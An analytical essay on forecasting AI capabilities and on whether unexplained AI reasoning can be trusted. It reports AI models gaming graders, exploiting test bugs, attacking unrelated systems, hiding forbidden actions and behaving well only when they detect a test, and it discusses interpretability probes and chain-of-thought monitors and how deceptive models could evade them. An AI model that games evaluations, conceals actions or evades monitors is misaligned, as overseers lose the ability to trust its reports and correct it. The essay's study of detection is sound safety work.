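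The most dependable forecasts concern training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law:

$L = 1.69 + \dfrac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \dfrac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens should have a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both by ten would take about 100 times as much computation and lower the loss to 1.81. The constants come from curve fitting, not from an account of what the model learns.

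Forecasters can't tell from a loss of 1.81 whether a model can solve an AIME problem, so they also need a way to predict scores from loss or compute. In 2023, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's success rate on groups of short coding problems. Most of the predictions were close, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only when the small models sometimes succeed.

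Companies now seldom disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders often base their forecasts on release dates. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compared six methods by testing them on 38 past models. Its own forecasts use one that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. Elo ratings are calculated from people's comparisons of pairs of models' answers.

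Another approach combines many benchmarks into one index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and tests on a single scale, and the Epoch AI Capabilities Index uses the same approach. In simplified form, the expected score is

$s = \sigma(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b))$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise. With a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 1.5, models at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the scale should score 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. The index can keep rising after one test saturates, because harder tests take over. Its units depend on the chosen curve, though, so a straight line on the index is partly a product of that choice.

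When there is no long record of scores, forecasters rely on expert judgement, which tends to be overconfident. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked people for 90% confidence intervals on questions about AI. On a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them.

### One extrapolation, with its error

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt each task six times, and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success:

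$P = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to complete a task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the model succeeds half the time, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, and the model usually works several times faster.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. For the best models since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 131 days (107 to 161). The end of 2026 is about 400 days after the release, so the trend implies

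$320 \times 2^{400/131} \approx 2{,}660 \text{ minutes}$

or about 44 hours. Taking the pessimistic end of both ranges gives 16 hours, and the optimistic end gives 162. Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once. If they were independent, the range would be roughly 21 to 115 hours.

The choice of starting year affects the forecast about as much as statistical error does. METR's doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019 and 89 days if it starts in 2024, which imply time horizons of 22 hours and 122 hours, respectively.

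The 131-day trend did well in an early check. It implies about 8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The trend passes 16 hours in June 2026. But in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so those tasks can't show whether the December forecast is right.

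The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Also, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

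### How forecasts have done

In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored this and other forecasts from the previous 18 months. Most predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

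Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters, and three of the five results fell within his stated ranges. He underestimated progress on the other two. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected models to score 23% by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year earlier.

A different group did much better over a single year. Epoch AI reports a survey in which 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals who expected fast progress, forecast scores for the end of 2025.

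| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast (%) | Median forecast (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0 (24 after o3) | 40 | 40.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55.0 (71.7 after o3) | 88 | 80.9 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35 | 62 | 82 |

The Cybench forecasts were probably wrong partly because many forecasters relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend.

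Simple trend lines would have predicted FrontierMath scores well, but only with the right starting point. Extending the 2025 rise from 2% to 40.7% for another year gives 79% for the end of 2026. A better method uses log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which allows for scores flattening near 0% and 100%. The log-odds rose from −3.89 to −0.38 during 2025, and an equal rise in 2026 gives 96%. Measuring the log-odds rise from o3's 24% instead gives 60%. All three estimates are more accurate than Todd's 32%, but they use the score from the end of 2025, which he didn't have. Epoch AI also corrected the benchmark in June 2026, so the scores don't all come from the same version.

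A trend line that forecasters published in advance also held up. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* measured models by their Brier score, the average squared error of their probability forecasts. The best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. Model scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and extending that trend in a straight line put parity in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that models likely reached parity slightly earlier than the central estimate. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment.

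Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, combined a trend with judgement, and her forecast was still too low. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she forecast 24 hours, in case progress had sped up. By March she expected more than 100 hours.

Beliefs about what models lack have sometimes made forecasts worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though full validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%, partly because of a guess about mechanism, which was that the gap between hard problems with known answers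 and ones that need new ideas would be larger.

Forecasts of a jump in capabilities can also be wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt recalls reasonably strong arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning might raise time horizons to 8 hours by August 2025. Companies scaled it up, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate.

### Why score forecasts break

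One weak point is how the tests are scored. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tried with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts, so its point on the chart could move a long way without any change in the model.

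Saturation is another problem. As Understanding AI explains, METR can bracket a model's ability only if it has both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Choices in the analysis also affect estimates more near the top of the measured range. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' changed less.

New training methods can make forecasts from earlier data unreliable. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% in one step. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

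Forecasters often don't know how much computation a model uses to answer. In Greenblatt's tests on competition problems, Opus 4.5's score doubled when it wrote out its reasoning. Its training compute was the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only training compute can't predict both scores.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, including arithmetic, scores stayed near chance until models reached a certain size, then rose sharply. If abilities develop this way, researchers cannot predict them from the scores of small models.

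Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and earns credit only if every token is right. As accuracy per token rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 98%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.08% to 1.2%, 12% and 67%. Steady improvement in the model therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps mostly disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or nearly so.

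Scoring methods don't explain every sudden improvement. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until training loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring. A smooth measure also helps a forecaster only if someone has chosen it beforehand and knows how it relates to the result people care about, since a program that is 95% correct may still not run.

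### What knowledge of the inside has added

The clearest case of an internal measure anticipating a change comes from a tiny model. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It quickly memorised its training examples but did badly on others for thousands of steps before abruptly improving, a pattern known as grokking.

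The researchers worked out the network's final method. It represents each number as waves of a few frequencies and combines them with identities such as

$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$

They then went back through training and removed those frequencies from the network's output at each stage. This did steadily more damage to its answers on the training examples, starting well before its performance on new examples improved. The network had been building the general method while its test score barely improved. But the researchers had to study the finished network to know which frequencies to remove, so they couldn't have made this forecast in advance.

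Other internal changes occur at the same time as a jump in capability, too late to predict it. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They form during a short period of training, at the same time as models become much better at using earlier text. Nobody appears to have published an internal measure that predicted a benchmark jump in a frontier reasoning model.

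Knowing the training rule has been more useful. RLVR trains a model on the contrast between right and wrong answers, so the base model's success rate should predict where training will help. Akgül and colleagues used only problems that the base model solved some of the time, but not always. They cite a proof by Damek Davis and Benjamin Recht that common RLVR methods all raise some increasing function of the probability of a correct answer.

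The scores Akgül and colleagues list broadly fit this prediction. Mistral-7B averaged 5.6% on six mathematics tests before reinforcement learning and 5.5% after it. Qwen2.5-7B started at 35.1%, and two versions trained with reinforcement learning reached 41.0% and 48.5%. However, the two base models differ in other ways, and the researchers' own method raised Mistral's MATH-500 score from 19.9% to 31.7%. A success rate of zero on a particular problem doesn't rule out improvement either, because practice on easier problems can transfer, as it did in the experiment with letter-replacement rules.

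This forecast also requires no information about the model's internals. The success rate is measured from the model's behaviour, and the theory that makes it useful describes the training procedure.

### A ceiling that didn't hold

Partial explanations can suggest limits that turn out to be wrong. In 2025, some readers took the finding that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions on pass@k at large $k$ to mean that reasoning training would soon stop producing gains. If training only selects among solutions a base model already has, the base model's pass@k is an upper limit on the trained model's accuracy.

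Even under a strict ceiling, scores could still have risen a lot. In the training run by Yue and colleagues, the base model's pass@256 was more than twice the trained model's pass@1, so making the existing solutions dependable could have more than doubled the trained model's score. The ceiling also applies only to one base model, and developers kept building better ones. They can also add abilities through distillation, or use longer and more varied reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues called for better training methods, so they weren't treating their result as a permanent limit.

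The 94% score on FrontierMath shows that the original finding was a poor basis for predicting future models. It doesn't refute the finding, because outsiders can't run the base models behind such scores 1,000 times per problem. Readers of Apple's puzzle study could easily make a similar mistake by taking the point where its models failed as a limit on reasoning models in general.

### Which forecasts need a mechanism?

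Extending a trend by a year, on a test with checkable answers, usually hasn't required knowing the mechanism. Predicting when the trend will end is much harder. Suppose time horizons follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at 200 hours. With a start at 320 minutes and the same initial growth, the horizon would reach 37 hours after 400 days, compared with 44 if growth never slowed. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 alone spans a factor of four, so the data couldn't distinguish the two. METR declines to fit such a curve because, until growth slows, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. Forecasting the ceiling therefore requires knowing what drives progress and what could stop it.

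Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the forecast depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if it does, and only a steeper trend line if it doesn't.

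The relevant mechanism here is how AI speeds up research, which a map of a model's features wouldn't reveal. Outsiders have limited evidence about it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Trends are also little help in predicting how models will perform on new kinds of task. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in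 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that top Epoch AI's capabilities index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from tasks that were impossible as written, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, the internal figures show that a horizon measured on tidy software tasks can't simply be applied to other work.

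Knowing how a model does a task could help with this kind of forecast. For example, Llama3-8B uses range-detecting neurons for subtraction, which is a reason to expect errors on much larger numbers before anyone has tested them. Perfect scores on small numbers would not, on their own, be a reason to expect those errors.

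## Is trust justified when the reasoning is unexplained?

A missing explanation can matter very little or a great deal, depending on what someone trusts the model to do. A mathematician who accepts a model's proof is trusting one answer. A clinic that uses a model to read scans is trusting its reliability on a kind of task. A company that lets agents run its computers overnight also has to trust how they behave in conditions that nobody has tested.

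### Trusting one answer

Some answers are easy to check. If a model gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them, and it doesn't matter whether the model searched for them, remembered them or guessed.

Proof assistants make this possible for much longer arguments. Lean, which OpenAI used for many of the proofs in its October release, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs exactly. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check does not depend on how the model found the proof.

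A proof that passes Lean's checker shows that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the axioms and definitions, but not that the theorem means what people think it means. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 minus 3 is 0, and so is any number divided by zero, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning slightly. A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 17" has a valid proof, because there are no such primes. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, and check that nobody has added an extra axiom.

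Checking a formal statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the new theorem on the zeta function takes nine lines and uses the definition in Lean's public mathematics library, while the paper that proves it has 199 pages. They report that 42% of the October results have a complete Lean proof. As of 10 October, though, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

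For the other results, mathematicians have to read the papers, but they still don't need to know what happened inside the model, because a written proof contains everything needed to judge it.

Most tasks have no such check, because nobody can write down exactly what a correct answer would be. For example, the question of whether a contract exposes a company to a lawsuit can't be stated formally. Programs are an intermediate case, because tests cover only some inputs and a proof of correctness needs a precise specification, which can itself be wrong. Other answers, such as forecasts, can be checked only after the event, and some can be checked only by doing the whole job again.

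Whether an answer can be checked also affects training. Kambhampati pointed out to Quanta Magazine that code either runs or doesn't and a proof is either correct or not, which gives developers convenient training signals. Reasoning models have therefore improved most in the areas where users have the least need to trust them, because the answers can be checked.

### Trusting a track record

When people can't check a model's answer, they usually accept it because the model has been right about similar questions. Reliabilism, a philosophical theory of knowledge, holds that this can be enough, because a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, people trust their memory of what they ate for breakfast without knowing how the brain stores memories.

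In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow, and called this computational reliabilism. Without tracing the computation, people can find evidence that a simulation is reliable by testing it against known results, checking that small changes to the set-up don't change the conclusion, looking at past successes and failures, and asking experts for their judgement.

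The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument from medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works. Plausible theories of how treatments work have also led doctors to adopt some that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, showing that a system gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it does so. Kambhampati makes a similar complaint about people who read traces as thoughts, telling Quanta Magazine that "a fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory."

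The main objection is that a track record covers only conditions like those in which it was collected. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a medical example in 2015. Models trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more intensively. If a hospital had used the prediction to send such patients home, they would have lost the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers noticed the pattern because one of their models consisted of readable rules. They decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned similar patterns that they couldn't see.

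A randomised trial measures what happens when people use the system, so it can expose the problem, which testing the models on more old records would not have done. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial in *The Lancet*. About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists supported by AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which screening had missed, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

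The trial justifies using the software even without an explanation of how it recognises a tumour. But the trial tested one AI product working with radiologists in Sweden, so it provides much weaker evidence for using the same software without radiologists, or for using a different product. London accepts this restriction and would limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on.

The restriction is harder to follow with reasoning models. The Swedish trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and its full results came out in 2026. A company would have replaced its reasoning model several times by then. People also use these models for almost anything, so it is often unclear which record applies.

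Suppose a model has answered 970 of 1,000 tax questions correctly, but only 12 of the 20 that involved income from two countries. Someone with income from two countries could put its reliability at 97% or at 60%. The lower figure looks more relevant, but with 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the person is also retired, there may be no earlier cases like theirs. Philosophers call this the generality problem: any process belongs to many categories, each with its own success rate, and reliabilism doesn't determine which rate to use.

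A mechanistic explanation would help here. If researchers knew that the model ignores the second country unless the question mentions a treaty, they could separate the questions that mention one from those that don't, though they would still need the model's record to find its success rate on each group. Melanie Mitchell takes a similar position in Quanta Magazine. She points out that nobody knows which statistical associations AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, relies on, though it seems to work. But she also wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them where they can't verify the results.

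### Amodei's case for looking inside

A model's track record is least reliable as evidence of how it will behave in new conditions, especially if the model can recognise when it is being tested. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers can't predict or rule out harmful behaviour if they don't know what produces it. Behaviour is especially poor evidence about deception, and Amodei compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

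Amodei's goal is an "MRI for AI", a check-up that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and flaws that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again. He expected such a tool within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He also gave commercial reasons. For example, the law requires mortgage lenders to be able to explain their decisions, so an accurate but unexplained model isn't enough.

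As evidence of progress, Amodei described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others had to find it. More than one succeeded, and some got useful help from interpretability tools. This was easier than a real audit, because the teams knew that something was wrong. He acknowledged that much remained to be done. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, of which 30 million would be at most 3%.

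He also argued that partial progress in interpretability is useful because each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. This is probably his best reply to anyone who thinks the full scan is unattainable.

Amodei's view of the timing has changed. In 2025 he described a race between interpretability and AI's capabilities, and wrote that people couldn't stop the technology's progress but could steer it, though he wanted export controls to buy time. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them.

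That essay also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes looking inside a model as one of several factors that determine whether people lose control of it, along with how carefully developers train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

### Nanda's doubts about high assurance

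Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability was the only realistic way to make very reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he changed his mind. He agrees that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could behave perfectly in every test, but he objects that people who demand near-certainty from behavioural tests often don't demand it from interpretability.

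To certify that a model isn't deceptive, researchers would have to show that nothing inside it produces deception. Nanda asks in his post whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure they hadn't missed anything. Current tools leave errors that could hide something important, and a model that disguised its own activations would be even harder to check.

Nanda loosely suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Behavioural tests can't easily show this. It takes about 300 successes in a row to support a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to support one below 0.1%. Those successes would also have to come from trials in which the model could have done real harm and didn't realise it was being tested.

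He therefore recommends combining several imperfect methods. Some need no access to the model's internals, such as editing the chain of thought so that the model concludes nobody is testing it, or asking many copies the same question and looking for inconsistencies. Interpretability is a useful addition because it may fail for different reasons than the other methods do. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous models, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. But if 5% of dangerous models can evade every check for some shared reason, at least 5% get past, however many checks there are.

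Nanda and Amodei disagree less than it first appeared. Nanda wrote his post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then added a correction because Amodei hadn't explicitly gone that far. They still disagree about whether a highly reliable scan is likely. Nanda doesn't expect one without a major breakthrough, but he doesn't feel able to predict what research by large numbers of advanced AI systems could produce.

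A commenter on Nanda's post suggested getting around the problem of proving a negative by running only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with anything hidden there. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

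The other suggestion was that researchers only need to find out whether deception is rising or falling as models improve. That is much easier than proving that deception is absent. But if newer models hide deception better, the amount researchers detect could fall while the true amount rises.

Nanda has since become more doubtful about complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which he and colleagues published in December 2025, still treats ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but describes anything near a complete account as far out of reach. One obstacle is self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part does. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarized him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

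### Can a complex system reduce to readable parts?

Nanda doubts that researchers will fully explain how models work, while Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, question whether it makes sense to start with individual parts. They argue that language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and many weak interactions between them. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour in terms of individual neurons.

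Their most interesting argument compares the size of a model with the size of an explanation. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte. If the kilobyte captured everything the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same work. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to omit the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

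Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field's record is poor. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried a different set of texts. Researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, but those components explained less of the model's behaviour when the format of the questions changed slightly.

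In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite assumption, that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. They also argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question, and that a proper explanation must be falsifiable. On this view, if a neuron's supposed role disappears on new texts, the hypothesis about that role has failed its test, but other hypotheses may pass.

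The argument about size is also much stronger against explanations of everything a model might do than against explanations of a single output. A wrong answer from a terabyte database may be due to one mistyped entry, which can be explained in a line even though the whole database can't be summarized in a paragraph. Similarly, researchers could explain why a model made a particular mistake without compressing the whole model. The argument applies fully to whether a model will ever deceive us, because that question is about everything the model might do.

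Results from 2026 partly support both sides. Individual neurons seem more readable than Hendrycks and Hiscott assumed, but preserving nearly all of a large model's predictions takes far too many neurons for a short explanation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down approach to studying a model's internals, called representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them directly. They say a real MRI scan works in much the same way, since it shows which regions of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. Amodei's MRI analogy may therefore suit their approach better than circuit tracing.

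### What partial knowledge is worth

Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how partial knowledge can be useful. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model before release, the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic built a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of bad behaviour then rose to about 8%.

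The team was far from fully explaining how the model recognised tests, but it showed that the 0% was falsely reassuring. The 8% is less certain. The vector removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher, but steering can also disturb a model in other ways, so some of the bad behaviour may have been a side effect. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend tools like steering vectors, so the case supports working with internals in general more than it supports reverse-engineering.

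Probes can be useful in the same way. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls them a simple, boring technique that actually works. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are deceptive, and a probe flags 80% of those along with 1% of the honest ones. The chance that a flagged answer is deceptive is

$\dfrac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 45\%$

A flag from the probe raises the chance from 1% to 45%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.2%.

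The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence of honesty if the probe is bad at detecting the kind of deception that occurs. If it catches only 20% of cases, an unflagged answer still has a 0.8% chance of being deceptive, hardly lower than before. A flagged answer has a 17% chance, which is high enough to justify investigating. To rely on the absence of a flag, researchers need to know how often the probe misses deception, and they mostly have only artificial examples on which to measure this. When the probe does flag an answer, they can at least examine that answer by other means.

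A flag from the probe isn't always strong evidence of deception. If the probe also flagged 20% of honest answers, a flagged answer would have only a 4% chance of being deceptive. Even a correct flag may not persuade anyone. One commenter on Nanda's post doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince others that the model was deceptive unless it had also behaved badly.

Similarly, a chain of thought in which a model plans to hide something is good reason to investigate, but a clean one is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because models often leave out things that affected their answers. Nanda argued for monitoring chains of thought because a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,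 so a clean chain of thought from it rules out less than one from its predecessors.

This is one reason why Lindsey's team now puts more effort into monitoring activations directly. Another is that Claude and other systems have actually misbehaved, attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. After such an incident, investigators want to know what led the model to take a particular action. That question is much narrower than whether the model is safe in general, and partial methods have a better chance of answering it.

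Developers still have to decide whether to use a model when their checks have found no problems. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have an unknown, severe and pervasive tendency to act against its intentions. It bases this judgement on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each of these alone supports only a judgement of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

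Combining these lines of evidence into "very unlikely" is reasonable to the extent that they could go wrong independently. But Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, that could weaken both the behavioural tests and the reassuring experience with earlier models, because Anthropic also judged those models partly by how they behaved in tests.
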